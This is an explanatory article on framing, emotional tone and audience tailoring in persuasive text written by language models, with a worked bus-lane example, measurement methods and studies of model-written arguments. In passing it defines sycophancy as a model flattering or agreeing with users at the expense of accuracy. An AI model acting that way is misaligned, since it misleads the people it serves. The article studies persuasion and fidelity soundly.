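# Framing, tone and audience tailoring in AI-generated persuasive text

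## What can change in a message while the facts stay the same

AI-generated persuasive text is writing that a language model (an AI system trained to produce text) composes to change what people believe or do. Examples include charity appeals, campaign leaflets, health agency reminders and residents' letters to the council. The person requesting the text can keep the facts fixed and vary which fact comes first, whether the numbers count successes or failures, how angry the prose sounds, how long the sentences are, and which readers it addresses. Human persuaders have always made these choices, but with a language model one person can produce fifty versions in an afternoon from the same list of facts. Psychologists and communication scholars developed most of the terms for these choices long before language models existed, and researchers who study AI-generated persuasion have borrowed them.

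### Frames

*Framing* (Entman, 1993) defines framing as selecting some aspects of an issue and making them more salient, meaning more noticeable, meaningful or memorable. A writer can use a frame to define a problem, diagnose its cause, pass moral judgment and recommend a remedy, though many texts do only some of these. Entman's example was the cold war frame in US foreign news. Reporters who used it treated a civil war abroad as a problem, named communist rebels as the cause, condemned atheistic aggression and favored American support for the other side.

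Placement, repetition and familiar symbols make a point salient, but salience also depends on the reader. A reader may notice a point mentioned once in an obscure paragraph if it fits their beliefs, while another reader misses a point that is heavily stressed. Researchers therefore need experiments to show that a frame influenced anyone, because finding it in a text is not enough.

Scholars have used "framing" to mean two different things, which *The Implications of Framing Effects for Citizen Competence* (Druckman, 2001) distinguishes. Equivalency framing describes the same fact in different but logically equivalent words, such as 95% employment or 5% unemployment, and 97% fat-free or 3% fat. Emphasis framing stresses one true consideration over another, so the information itself differs. A speaker can present a Ku Klux Klan rally as a matter of free speech or of public safety, and people's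 opinion of the rally can depend on which they hear. Readers can work out the unemployment rate from the employment rate, but they can't work out the public safety concerns from a message that only discusses free speech.

It is sometimes unclear whether two wordings mean the same thing. In the mid-1970s, 44 to 48% of Americans would "not allow" a Communist to give a speech, but only about 22% would "forbid" it. Druckman accepts such pairs as equivalency framing only if someone can show that the two wordings mean the same thing. Equivalence is easier to show with numbers, and according to *Equivalence and emphasis frames*, a reference entry, most political issues involve some quantity that a writer can express in two equivalent ways.

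The best-known example of equivalency framing comes from *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1981). Tversky and Kahneman asked students at Stanford University and the University of British Columbia to imagine that the United States was preparing for "an unusual Asian disease" that would probably kill 600 people, and to choose between two programs for fighting it. One group read descriptions of the programs in terms of lives saved, and the other in terms of deaths.

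| Wording | Sure option | Gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Lives saved (152 respondents) | "200 people will be saved": 72% chose this | 1/3 probability of saving all 600, 2/3 probability of saving no one: 28% |
| Deaths (155 respondents) | "400 people will die": 22% chose this | 1/3 probability that nobody dies, 2/3 probability that all 600 die: 78% |

All four options have the same expected toll of 400 deaths among 600 people, since a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 saves 200 on average. Yet most respondents chose the certain outcome when the options were described as lives saved, and the gamble when they were described as deaths. Tversky and Kahneman's explanation was that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and that each additional life saved or lost matters slightly less to them than the one before. Saving 200 people for certain therefore seems better than a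 one-in-three chance of saving 600, while 400 certain deaths seem worse than a two-in-three chance of 600 deaths.

The two wordings are not quite equivalent, though, because "200 people will be saved" doesn't say what happens to the other 400. A student who took it to mean "at least 200" would have thought this program better than one in which 400 people were certain to die. Sahn, Stoker and Lerman, in *Equivalency Framing of Problems and Policy Solutions*, used pairs that stated the same fact without that gap, such as 80% of Americans living close enough to a hospital for adequate emergency care, or 20% living too far away. They surveyed 3,510 US adults in January 2020. Averaged over four issues, the negative wording raised anger by 0.67 points on a seven-point scale, and the priority people wanted government to give the problem by 0.28. Other respondents read about a policy to fix the problem,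 and their support was the same whether the policy was described as raising the positive percentage or lowering the negative one.

Such reactions may be reasonable. Sahn and colleagues discuss an explanation that psychologists call information leakage. Sports analysts talk about a team's win rate when it is playing well and its loss rate when it is playing badly, so a listener can sensibly take the choice of words as a hint about what is normal. Two accurate versions of the same number may then give two readers incompatible ideas of the usual level.

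### Tone, style and audience

Emotional register is the kind and strength of feeling that a text expresses or that its writer tries to arouse. Style covers wording, sentence complexity, length and format, as distinct from the claims. A writer can in principle change both without adding or removing information, for example by keeping every figure and changing "late" to "infuriatingly late", but it is easy to change the content by accident. "Hopelessly late" makes a claim about how late something is, and a writer who halves the length of a text usually drops some of its content. A useful check is information density, the number of checkable factual claims in a message or conversation. If the angry version contains eight such claims and the calm one five, a difference in their effects can't be attributed to tone alone.

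Tailoring means writing different versions of a message for different groups or individuals. Personalization is tailoring to one person using data about them. Researchers use both terms inconsistently. In *Clarifying the Concepts of Personalization and Tailoring of eHealth Technologies*, ten Klooster, Kip and colleagues (2024) collected 28 definitions of tailoring and 16 of personalization, some of them contradictory, from health-technology studies and interviews with experts. Some researchers use "tailoring" only for groups, while others use it only for individuals and call the group version "targeting".

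Dividing the work into two steps is more helpful than the labels. Ten Klooster and colleagues adapt these steps from earlier research: segmentation, which means splitting up the audience, and adaptation, which means changing something for each part of it. A program that inserts the reader's first name segments the audience down to one person but makes only a trivial adaptation. Adaptation can also change the content, as when only people who say they eat no fruit get the arguments for eating it.

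Whether tailoring changes the information depends on what the writer adapts. Shortening sentences for younger readers changes only the style. Giving farmers the irrigation figures from a budget and commuters the road figures is emphasis framing by audience, and each group learns something the other does not. Moral reframing, which is arguing for a position from the audience's moral values instead of those of the position's usual supporters, also works by emphasis. For example, a writer might defend a clean-air rule as a patriotic duty to readers who are unsympathetic to environmentalists. Sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy, can look similar because the text also varies with the reader, but the loss of accuracy distinguishes it from tailoring in general.

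### Reach, persuasion and accuracy

People who say that a message "worked" may mean that it reached many people or that it persuaded them. Reach is how many people see, click or share a text. Persuasive effect is the difference in average attitude between people who got the message and a control group, usually given in percentage points. Accuracy is how well the text matches the facts, and neither reach nor persuasive effect is evidence of it.

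Jennifer Allen, Duncan Watts and David Rand studied vaccine news on Facebook during the first three months of the US rollout in 2021. They showed thousands of survey participants the headlines of 130 vaccine stories and measured the effect on their intention to get vaccinated. According to MIT Sloan's *Misleading COVID-19 headlines from mainstream sources did more harm on Facebook* (2024), they then used the results to predict the effect of 13,206 widely viewed links, and combined each prediction with the link's number of viewers. Links that fact-checkers had flagged as misinformation did more damage per view than the others, but got only 0.3% of the 2.7 billion views. The most-viewed link, with 54.9 million views, was a mainstream newspaper story about a doctor who had died two weeks after vaccination. Anyone who saw only the headline would probably have blamed the vaccine, although the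 article acknowledged that the cause of death was uncertain.

*Truthful yet misleading Facebook posts drove COVID vaccine reluctance*, a news report from CIDRAP, an infectious-disease center at the University of Minnesota, says that unflagged vaccine-skeptical content lowered vaccination intentions by 2.28 percentage points per Facebook user, compared with 0.05 for flagged content. These figures are predictions based on survey answers about intentions, not observed refusals. The 46-fold difference arose almost entirely because users saw the unflagged content far more often. The flagged falsehoods were persuasive but little seen, while the doctor headline was very widely seen and true word for word.

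### Factual fidelity

A checker looking for false statements would have passed that headline. Factual fidelity is a stricter standard, which requires that the claims are true, the material caveats are present, and the versions of a text agree with one another.

Professional fact-checkers already consider what a statement leaves out. *PolitiFact*'s rating scale, which appears in *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (2025), reserves "true" for accurate statements with nothing significant missing. A statement with an element of truth that ignores critical facts can be rated as low as "mostly false". Lawyers distinguish a pure omission, where a speaker says nothing, from a half-truth, where the speaker tells the truth "only so far as it goes" and leaves out critical qualifications. The U.S. Supreme Court relied on this distinction to decide *Macquarie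 Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L.P.* (2024), a case about what companies must disclose to investors. *Artful Paltering* (Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2017) calls the deliberate kind of half-truth "paltering", which means actively using truthful statements to convey a misleading impression. *Latent Causal Void* (2026) cites research that turned real news stories into misinformation solely through controlled, step-by-step omission.

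No text can include everything, so someone has to decide which caveats are material. Under the *Policy Statement on Deception* of the US Federal Trade Commission, which polices advertising, an omission is material if it is likely to affect the consumer's conduct or decision about the product. When a seller aims a message at a particular group, the commission judges it from that group's perspective. If the same two rules are applied to arguments about public policy, the caveats a text needs depend on who will read it. A detail that most residents could do without may decide the matter for parents or shopkeepers.

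In *What's Left Unsaid?*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) devised a procedure for detecting misleading omissions in news previews, the headline and picture that people see on social media before they click. The procedure simulates readers with language models. A model first writes down what a reader would gather from the preview alone, then from the full article. The preview counts as misleading if the difference substantially changes the apparent nature or implications of the event. Three human annotators largely agreed with the resulting labels. Previews misled more often by leaving out background than by changing the frame entirely.

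Language models are uneven at spotting such gaps. In the same tests, Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model, correctly passed 95% of the fair previews but caught only 42% of the misleading ones. A version about thirty times larger caught 76%. Li and colleagues had kept only previews on which two other models gave the same verdict, so these were the clear cases. Misleading previews could be repaired without making the headline much longer. The researchers allowed at most three extra words, and tried both a minimal edit that kept the original style and a free rewrite that put the facts first. When the picture created the false impression, a new headline sometimes could not remove it.

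The third part of fidelity is that different versions of a text agree with each other. Suppose a campaign tells tenants that a housing plan will bring rents down and tells landlords that it will keep them up. At least one of those messages is wrong, but a fact-checker who saw only one might find a forecast to support it. The versions can be worded differently, as long as a tenant who read the landlords' leaflet would recognize the same plan.

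### Five facts in four versions

Imagine a town council that is considering a bus lane on Mill Street. Five facts are beyond dispute:

1. At present 80% of buses on the street run on time and 20% run late.
2. During a trial of the lane, 90% ran on time and 10% ran late.
3. The trial took place in summer, when traffic is light, and nobody has tested the lane in winter.
4. The lane would cost $600,000, which the town would raise by charging each of its 10,000 households $5 a month for a year.
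5. The lane would remove 40 of the street's 100 parking spaces.

A neutral version might read:

> The council is considering a bus lane on Mill Street. In a summer trial, the share of buses running on time rose from 80% to 90%. Nobody has tested the lane in winter traffic. It would cost $600,000, or $5 a month per household for a year, and would remove 40 of the street's 100 parking spaces.

The message includes all five facts and states them accurately. The writer still chose to put the benefit first, give the percentages of buses that were on time, and state the charge by the month. That last choice can increase support. Sahn and colleagues mention an experiment in which people supported an education initiative more strongly when its cost was given as $250 a month than as $3,000 a year.

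The loss-framed version changes the first two facts:

> One bus in five on Mill Street runs late. In a summer trial, a bus lane cut that to one in ten. Nobody has tested the lane in winter traffic. It would cost $600,000, or $5 a month per household for a year, and would remove 40 of the street's 100 parking spaces.

This is equivalency framing, and it again preserves fidelity, since both descriptions are correct. The improvement looks bigger because lateness has halved while punctuality has risen by only an eighth. A hurried writer might add that "without the lane, one bus in five will always run late", a forecast that none of the five facts supports.

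Now the angry version:

> One bus in five on Mill Street runs late, and passengers are right to be furious. A bus lane cut that to one in ten in a summer trial. Yes, nobody has tested it in winter traffic, it costs $600,000 ($5 a month per household for a year), and it takes 40 of the street's 100 parking spaces. We should build it anyway.

The emotional register and style have changed. The writer has also added a moral judgment and a remedy, two of Entman's four functions, and shifted some emphasis by repeating "yes", which plays down the drawbacks. The checkable claims are the same as before, so the message is still faithful to the facts. It would no longer be faithful if the writer added a sentence about how the council has ignored complaints for years, because that would be a sixth claim, and an unsupported one.

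The last version is for the people who own shops on the street:

> To the shop owners of Mill Street: customers who come by bus should be able to count on it. In a trial, a new bus lane cut the share of late buses from 20% to 10%. It would cost $600,000, or $5 a month per household for a year.

The writer has chosen an audience, appealed to its interests and left out two facts. Every factual claim is true, but the text still fails on fidelity because shop owners would probably most want to know about the loss of 40 parking spaces. It also matters that the trial ran in summer, especially to anyone who does most of their business in December. Adding one sentence fixes both omissions: "The trial ran in summer, so winter results are unknown, and the street would lose 40 of its 100 parking spaces." The letter is still tailored in its greeting, opening appeal and order, though it may well win over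 fewer shop owners.

A version for bus passengers who do not drive is a harder case. Parking hardly affects their decision, so the test of material caveats might let the writer leave it out. But the requirement that versions agree is a reason to include it, since passengers and shop owners would otherwise come to the same council meeting with different information about the bus lane.

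## How researchers measure framing effects

Researchers use content analysis to find out which frames a set of texts contains, and survey experiments to find out whether a frame changes people's minds. Researchers who run experiments still need content analysis, because testing one leaflet on 1,000 people doesn't measure how common such leaflets are.

### Counting frames in texts

A content analysis starts with a codebook, which lists and defines the frames and gives rules for doubtful cases. For residents' letters about the Mill Street bus lane, an entry might read: "Public safety. Code yes if the writer gives danger to passengers, cyclists or drivers as a reason for or against the lane. A passing mention of an accident does not count." At least two coders then independently read the same sample of letters and answer yes or no for every frame. If they agree well enough, they code the remaining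 letters. If they don't, the problem is often in the codebook, and the researchers revise it.

Judging "well enough" takes a statistic, because two coders who merely guessed would still agree quite often. A common choice is Cohen's kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 when the coders always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than they would by chance. Krippendorff's alpha is based on the same idea and also works with more than two coders. By a common convention, 0.80 is good and anything below about 0.67 is too unreliable to draw conclusions from.

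When a frame is rare, coders can agree on most texts and still have a low kappa. Suppose two coders each find the public safety frame in 10 of 100 letters, but only 4 letters are on both lists. They both answer no for 84 letters, so they agree on 88 out of 100. Two people who each said yes to a random tenth of the letters would agree on 82 on average, so kappa is only (0.88 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.33. If each coder had found the frame in half the letters, the same 88% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.76. A single letter can also change kappa a lot when the frame is rare. In this example, kappa rises from 0.33 to 0.41 if one coder changes one no to match the other's yes.

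*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compares language models with human coders on material from published research. It includes four studies in which fewer than 14% of the labels were positive. The human coders agreed on more than 85% of the texts in those studies, yet alpha was below 0.45. A low alpha for a rare frame may therefore reflect rarity as much as carelessness, and percentage agreement may be high even when the coders hardly ever found the frame in the same texts.

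Agreement statistics also depend on when researchers calculate them. For *Computational frame analysis revisited* (2025), a study of language models as tools for analyzing news coverage, two of the researchers coded 100 articles for seven frames and reached an average kappa of 0.57. They discussed their disagreements, independently recoded the articles on which they had differed, and reached 0.84. Because they didn't recode the articles on which they already agreed, the second figure could hardly have been lower than the first. It shows that two colleagues could settle most of their differences by talking, but 0.57 is probably the better guide to how well two strangers would agree when applying the same codebook to new articles.

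One of the two then coded 400 more articles alone, and the team trained three older kinds of text classifier on those labels. Newer language models don't need the 400 examples. A researcher can paste in the codebook as instructions and have the model code ten thousand letters overnight. The researcher still has to check the results, usually by having people code a random sample, adjusting the instructions without looking at that sample, and then comparing the model's answers with theirs frame by frame.

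People disagree with each other, so a fairer test of a model than perfect agreement is whether it disagrees with people more than they disagree among themselves. The result still depends on which people are used. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* used three coders as its human benchmark and compared them with the original annotators of three studies and with subject specialists. The researchers found no systematic sign that their coders differed from these outsiders more than from one another. They still describe the result as a comparison of models and people who follow the same instructions, and make no claim about trained expert coders.

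Even a fairly accurate coder can distort a count. If 10% of the letters to drivers and 20% of the letters to bus passengers actually use the public safety frame, a model that catches 80% of the true cases and wrongly flags 5% of the rest will flag 12.5% and 20%. The measured gap is then 7.5 percentage points instead of 10, and more than a third of the flagged letters to drivers don't contain the frame. This example assumes the model has the same error rates on both sets. If it classifies angry letters less accurately than calm ones, and one audience gets the angry letters, the counts could differ even when the true rates are the same. Researchers who compare audiences therefore need to check the coder separately on each audience's texts.

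### A survey experiment on the bus lane

Suppose the council wants to know whether to describe its bus lane in terms of buses on time or buses late. It recruits 1,500 residents, and a computer randomly gives each of them one of three texts: the on-time version of the bus lane message, the late version, or a control text of similar length about library opening hours. Everyone then rates their support for the lane from 0 to 100.

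Random assignment makes the comparison fair because it spreads frequent bus passengers, car owners and people who dislike the council roughly evenly over the three groups. If the groups' average ratings then differ, either the text or chance caused the difference. Researchers use a confidence interval to account for chance. With 500 people per group and ratings that have a standard deviation of 25 points, the standard error of the difference between two groups is √(25²/500 + 25²/500), or about 1.6 points. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors, about 3.1 points, on either side of the estimate. If researchers repeated the experiment many times, about 95% of such intervals would include the true difference.

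| Text | Average support | Persuasive effect | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Library hours (control) | 50 | | |
| Buses on time | 56 | 6 points | 2.9 to 9.1 |
| Buses late | 59 | 9 points | 5.9 to 12.1 |

Both messages raised support, but the council wanted to compare the two wordings. The late version raised support by 3 points more than the on-time version, with an interval from −0.1 to 6.1. The late version's advantage could be about twice that estimate, or there could be no advantage at all, so the table doesn't establish that the loss frame worked better, though it is easy to read it that way.

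The choice of control text determines what the experiment measures. People who read about library hours learned nothing about the bus lane, so the 9-point effect reflects the whole message, including the trial, the price and the parking as well as the late wording. Only comparing the two bus lane versions isolates the effect of the wording.

Researchers can get a more precise estimate without recruiting more people by asking participants about the lane both before and after they read anything. Most of the variation in support comes from opinions that people already held, and researchers can subtract what the first answer predicts. If the two answers have a correlation of 0.8, the standard deviation falls from 25 points to 25 × √(1 − 0.8²) = 15. The same 3-point difference between wordings would then have an interval from 1.1 to 4.9, which would be enough to answer the council's question.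 The drawback is that people who have just written down an opinion may want to look consistent, or may guess what the survey is for.

Researchers usually add a manipulation check, a question that tests whether people noticed what varied between versions. Here it might be "Did the text describe how many buses were late, or how many were on time?" If hardly anyone can answer, a null result is weak evidence about framing. Excluding the people who fail is risky because one version may be easier to remember than the other. If so, the people who pass in one group will differ from those who pass in the other, and the comparison will lose the benefit of random assignment.

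Many teams also preregister their studies. They publish their hypotheses and planned analysis before they collect data, so that they can't later choose the comparison that makes their results look best.

### Whether the effect lasts

A persuasive text's effect tends to look larger soon after people read it than it does later, so some researchers survey the same people again. The online appendix for Alexander Coppock's *The Persistence of Survey Experimental Treatment Effects* gives results for two such experiments about free trade. In a sample from GfK, a survey company, a frame critical of free trade lowered support by 0.14 on the study's scale at first and by 0.02 in the follow-up. Among workers on MTurk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, the drop was 0.13 at first and 0.06 later.

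About 14% of the effect survived in one sample and 43% in the other, but both percentages are very uncertain. The 14% has a standard error of 24 percentage points, so the effect could have disappeared completely, or more than half of it could have survived. The favorable frame had initially moved the GfK sample by only −0.01, and the standard error of its surviving share was about 7,300 percentage points. Researchers tend to report persistence only for messages that worked at first, because they can't measure the decay of an effect that didn't occur.

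### Separating the frame from the information

The two bus lane versions contained the same facts, but most political framing experiments use emphasis frames, which give each group different information. If the groups' opinions then differ, the cause may be the presentation, the information or both. Sahn and colleagues found that hardly any of the large political literature on framing dealt with equivalent descriptions of actual problems and solutions.

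A reader who opposes the bus lane after learning that it would remove 40 parking spaces has responded to a relevant fact, and it would be odd to call that manipulation. Flusberg, Holmes and colleagues (2024) review framing research and treat framing effects in general as a sensible response to messages that communicate different information. They also consider framing unavoidable, since every description has to take some form.

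A better experiment would vary the information and the emphasis independently. Some people would get a text with the parking figure and some without. Within each group, half would read a version that dwells on parking and half a version that dwells on punctuality. Comparing people who got the figure with people who didn't would show the effect of the information. Comparing the two versions among people who all got the figure would show the effect of the emphasis. Leeper and Slothuus titled a 2015 working paper *Can Citizens Be Framed? How Information More than Emphasis Changes Opinions* (cited in Amsalem and Zoizner, 2020, *Real, but Limited*), which suggests they would expect the information to have the larger effect.

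### A model with a frame and a signal

*Information Design with Large Language Models* (Dütting, Hossain and colleagues, 2025) starts from a standard economic model called Bayesian persuasion, in which a sender knows the true state of the world and a receiver does not. The sender commits to a rule that sets how likely each signal is in each state. The receiver sees the signal, updates their belief by Bayes' rule and takes the action that then looks best. Wording is irrelevant in this model because a signal matters only through its correlation with the true state.

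Dütting and colleagues add a frame, which the sender chooses before seeing the true state. The frame sets the receiver's starting belief, and the signal then updates it. Their example is a clothing brand with one slogan for a whole product line and a different discount on each product. The slogan can make shoppers think of quality or fashion, but it can't be evidence about a given jacket because it is the same whether the jacket is good or bad. The discounts are evidence, since shoppers can learn from experience how discounts relate to quality.

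For a question with two possible answers, such as whether the bus lane will work in winter, the model comes down to one formula. Let p be the belief that the frame produces, a the probability of seeing the evidence if the lane works, and b the probability of seeing it if the lane doesn't:

belief after the evidence = p × a / (p × a + (1 − p) × b)

Suppose the late version leaves readers 60% confident that the lane will work in winter, while the on-time version leaves them 40% confident. Both groups then hear that an engineer's winter simulation supported the lane. That result has an 80% chance if the lane works and a 30% chance if it doesn't. Confidence rises to 0.48 / (0.48 + 0.12) = 80% among readers of the late version and 0.32 / (0.32 + 0.18) = 64% among readers of the on-time version.

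The evidence has narrowed the gap from 20 percentage points to 16. If two more independent simulations were equally favorable, the groups would be at about 97% and 93%. In terms of odds, the late version starts at 3 to 2 and the on-time version at 2 to 3, a ratio of 2.25. Each favorable simulation multiplies both odds by 2.67, so the ratio stays at 2.25 however much evidence is added. Measured in percentage points, framing has the largest effect on people who are still undecided after hearing the evidence.

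A small error in measuring the starting belief can lead researchers to predict the wrong action. For example, residents might sign a petition for the lane if they are at least 70% confident after hearing about one simulation. A resident who starts at 47% ends just above 70% and signs, while one who starts at 46% ends just below it and doesn't. Dütting and colleagues prove that such jumps in behavior are a general feature of the problem when the sender can change the frame but not the signals. Finding even an approximately best frame is then NP-hard, which means that no known method does it efficiently in every case. When the sender can redesign the signals to suit the frame, the jumps disappear and the problem becomes easier to approximate.

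Under the model, wording can be classed as a frame or a signal by asking whether the writer would have used the same words if the facts had been different. A press officer who always reports late buses is framing. One who reports late buses in bad months and punctual buses in good months is sending a signal, because a regular reader can tell from the choice of words alone whether the month was good or bad. Dütting and colleagues therefore exclude such wording from their definition of a frame.

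The model doesn't specify how a frame produces a starting belief, which might be a reasonable inference from how people normally talk. A more serious limit is that it assumes every framing effect works through beliefs about facts. The supporting evidence includes an experiment in which players behaved differently when the same game was called the "Community Game" or the "Stock Market Game", apparently because the name changed what they expected others to do. But a resident can accept every fact about a rally, read a free speech frame, and decide that free speech matters more than they had thought. That looks like a change in values, which the model doesn't naturally account for. An angry tone may also work by making people care more, without changing what they believe.

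### When the other side answers

Most framing experiments show each person only one frame, whereas in a real campaign opponents respond with their own. Sniderman and Theriault (2004), in *The Structure of Political Argument and the Logic of Issue Framing*, gave some people both sides' frames at once. These people tended to choose the position that fitted their existing values rather than being swayed by the frames. This suggests that much of the effect found in one-frame experiments came from leaving out the opposing frame.

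In *Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies*, Chong and Druckman (2007) tested how framing affected adults' and college students' opinions on urban growth and on an extremist group's right to hold a rally. They varied the strength of the frames and how often participants saw them. Strength mattered more than repetition. Competition between frames changed their effects but did not remove them, since a strong frame could still prevail over a weak one.

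The free trade experiments in Coppock's appendix fit this second picture, at least on the surface. They included a group that read both frames:

| Change in support for free trade | GfK sample | MTurk sample |
|---|---|---|
| Favorable frame | −0.01 | −0.04 |
| Critical frame | −0.14 | −0.13 |
| Both frames | −0.11 | −0.14 |

People who read both frames reacted much like people who had read only the critical one. This isn't a demanding test of competition between frames, however, because the favorable frame failed to raise support even when people read it alone.

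### How large the effects are

Meta-analysis combines the results of many experiments. To compare studies that used different scales, meta-analysts often divide each effect by the standard deviation of the outcome. In the bus lane example, the 9-point effect of the late version becomes 9/25 = 0.36, and the 3-point difference between wordings becomes 0.12. By a widely used convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

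Amsalem and Zoizner combined 138 experiments on political framing. They found medium-sized effects on attitudes and emotions, small effects in the more realistic studies with competing frames, and negligible effects on behavior. The behavioral result matters most to a campaign that wants votes or donations. The attitude figure also has the information problem, since much of this literature uses emphasis frames, and it averages very different treatments. Some meta-analysts narrow the question for that reason. Brugman (2019), in *Metaphorical framing in political discourse through words vs concepts*, pooled data from 34,783 people on verbal metaphors in politics alone, because the effects of metaphor may differ by domain or medium.

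Gain and loss framing in health messages has produced much smaller effects. A gain-framed leaflet describes the benefits of flossing, while a loss-framed one describes the harms of not flossing. O'Keefe and Jensen (2007) reviewed 93 studies of messages about preventing disease, with more than 21,000 participants, and found that gain frames were slightly more persuasive (a correlation of 0.03). This equals about 0.06 standard deviations, or 1.5 points on the bus lane scale. Even this small advantage seemed to come mainly from messages about dental hygiene. Nabi and colleagues (2019) called the gain-loss framing effect "elusive" in the title of a later meta-analysis.

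O'Keefe and Jensen compared one frame with another, not with a control text, so their results don't show that health messages fail. Both leaflets may have worked about equally well. Wording had a much larger effect in the disease problem, where it moved the share of people who chose the sure option by 50 percentage points. But those students were choosing between options in an imaginary emergency and had no opinion to start with, whereas most people already have a view about flossing.

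### Why tailoring is so hard to detect

Researchers test whether a message works by comparing people who read it with people who didn't. To test whether tailoring works, they must also check whether the message works better on its intended audience than on others. This difference between two differences, which statisticians call an interaction, is much harder to estimate. The statistician Andrew Gelman gave a rule of thumb in the title of a 2018 blog post, *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction*.

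Take an experiment with N people, half of them bus passengers and half drivers. In each group, half read a letter written for passengers and half read the control text. Individual ratings have a standard deviation of σ. The main effect is the average rating of everyone who read the letter minus the average of everyone who didn't. Each average comes from N/2 people, so

standard error of the main effect = √(σ²/(N/2) + σ²/(N/2)) = 2σ/√N

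The interaction is the letter's effect on passengers minus its effect on drivers. It involves four averages, each from only N/4 people, and the errors of all four add up:

standard error of the interaction = √(4 × σ²/(N/4)) = 4σ/√N

The interaction's standard error is therefore twice the main effect's. The interaction is probably also smaller. Gelman assumes it is half the size, as it would be if the letter raised support by 7.5 points among passengers and 4.5 among drivers, for an average of 6 and a difference of 3. The interaction's ratio of effect to standard error is then a quarter of the main effect's. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the sample size, so matching the main effect's ratio takes 4² = 16 times as many people.

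If the standard deviation is 25, the council would need about 540 people to have an 80% chance of detecting the 6-point average effect at the usual level of statistical significance. It would need about 8,700 to have the same chance of detecting the 3-point difference between passengers and drivers.

The factor depends on the assumption about size, as Gelman's second post under that title (2023) shows:

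| Effect in group A | Effect in group B | Average effect | Difference | Sample needed for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 25 | 20 | 10 | 16 times as large |
| 10 | 30 | 20 | 20 | 4 times as large |
| 0 | 40 | 20 | 40 | the same |

A letter that appeals strongly to one audience and not at all to another is no harder to study than an ordinary message. But Gelman thinks that when a treatment works on people in general, it is reasonable to expect only moderate differences between groups, which require larger samples to detect.

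Researchers who ignore this can miss a real effect or overestimate it. A study with an 80% chance of detecting the main effect has only a 10% chance of detecting an interaction half as large, so it will usually find no interaction even when tailoring helps. When it does detect the interaction, the estimate will be on average more than three times too high, because only an exaggerated estimate could reach statistical significance in so small a study. If a journal published only the significant results, its readers would conclude that tailoring rarely works but has a large effect when it does.

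To test whether the letter affects two groups differently, researchers need to estimate the difference between its effects on them. A common mistake is to check only whether each group's interval excludes zero. Suppose an experiment with 1,000 people finds that the letter raised support by 8 points among passengers, with an interval from 3.6 to 12.4, and by 4 points among drivers, with an interval from −0.4 to 8.4. Only the passengers' interval excludes zero, but the difference between the groups is 4 points, with an interval from −2.2 to 10.2, so the letter may well have been equally effective in both.

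Comparing matched with mismatched messages doesn't reduce the required sample size either. If the council writes one letter for passengers and another for drivers and assigns them at random, it can compare everyone who got the letter written for their group with everyone who got the other one. That comparison has a smaller standard error, 2σ/√N, but the advantage it measures is only half of the interaction, so the ratio of effect to standard error is the same as before. Asking for people's opinions beforehand does help. If it cuts the standard deviation from 25 to 15, the required sample falls from 8,700 people to about 3,100. Detecting the main effect would then take fewer than 200, so the interaction would still need about 16 times as many people.

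## Text analysis: how machine-written persuasion is framed and styled

Researchers have used content analysis to study texts written by language models, usually comparing them with human texts on the same subject. This method describes the texts, not their effect on readers.

### How model arguments differ from human ones

*Large Language Models are as persuasive as humans, but how?* (Carrasco-Farré, 2024) is an early comparison of persuasive arguments written by AI and by humans. It used data from an experiment at the AI company Anthropic, in which participants rated their agreement with a claim, read an argument for it and rated their agreement again. The 56 claims included "Lab-grown meats should be allowed to be sold". Anthropic's model Claude 3 Opus, which newer models have long since overtaken, was about as persuasive as the human writers. Carrasco-Farré looked for differences between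 the model's writing and the humans', using 1,251 responses from the experiment (672 to arguments by Claude, 522 to human arguments and 57 from the control group).

The measure of grammatical complexity was the Flesch-Kincaid formula, which estimates the US school grade a reader needs:

grade = 0.39 × words per sentence + 11.8 × syllables per word − 15.59

Lexical complexity was measured by perplexity, which is 2^H, where H = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x) and p(x) is word x's share of the text. A text that used 100 different words equally often would score 100. The AFINN dictionary scores sentiment by adding points for positive words and subtracting them for negative ones. A second dictionary counts words tied to five moral foundations (care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity) and to their opposites, such as harm and cheating.

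| Average per argument | Human writers | Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|
| Reading level (school grade) | 12.16 | 13.26 |
| Perplexity | 102.69 | 111.39 |
| Sentiment | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Moral language | 9.91 | 12.09 |

Claude's arguments were harder to read than the human ones and used more varied vocabulary and more moral language, but they were no more positive or negative in tone. The gap in reading level was modest, equivalent to making sentences about three words longer or adding one syllable in every eleven words. The difference in moral vocabulary was more visible. "Suffering" appeared 111 times in Claude's arguments and 9 times in the human ones, while "love" appeared 9 times in Claude's and 30 times in the human ones.

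Carrasco-Farré seems to have counted each argument three times, once for each participant who read it. Claude wrote about 56 claims under four different prompts, which makes 224 arguments, exactly a third of the reported 672, and every word count in the paper is a multiple of three. Counting each argument three times would make the confidence intervals too narrow by a factor of about 1.7. The differences in reading level, vocabulary and overall moral language are large enough to remain significant after a correction, but some smaller ones, such as Claude's greater use of care words, are not.

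Claude's style also varied with the prompt. When it played an expert in rhetoric, its reading level matched the human writers' and its sentiment was slightly more positive. Under all four prompts, it used more moral language than people did.

Carrasco-Farré raises the possibilities that moral language makes up for difficult prose and that readers treat effort as a sign of substance, but doesn't claim to have shown a causal link. The two sets of arguments could also be equally persuasive because neither feature matters.

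Modzelewski, Golik and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI-Generated Persuasion Be Detected?*, made a more controlled comparison by pairing texts. They took 1,500 persuasive English passages written by people, from news articles, diplomats' posts on X and a Reddit forum where users try to change each other's minds. Four models paraphrased each passage, rewrote it to persuade more strongly, and rewrote it to persuade more subtly. The models also wrote a persuasive text from a short factual summary of each passage. The researchers then measured 196 linguistic features.

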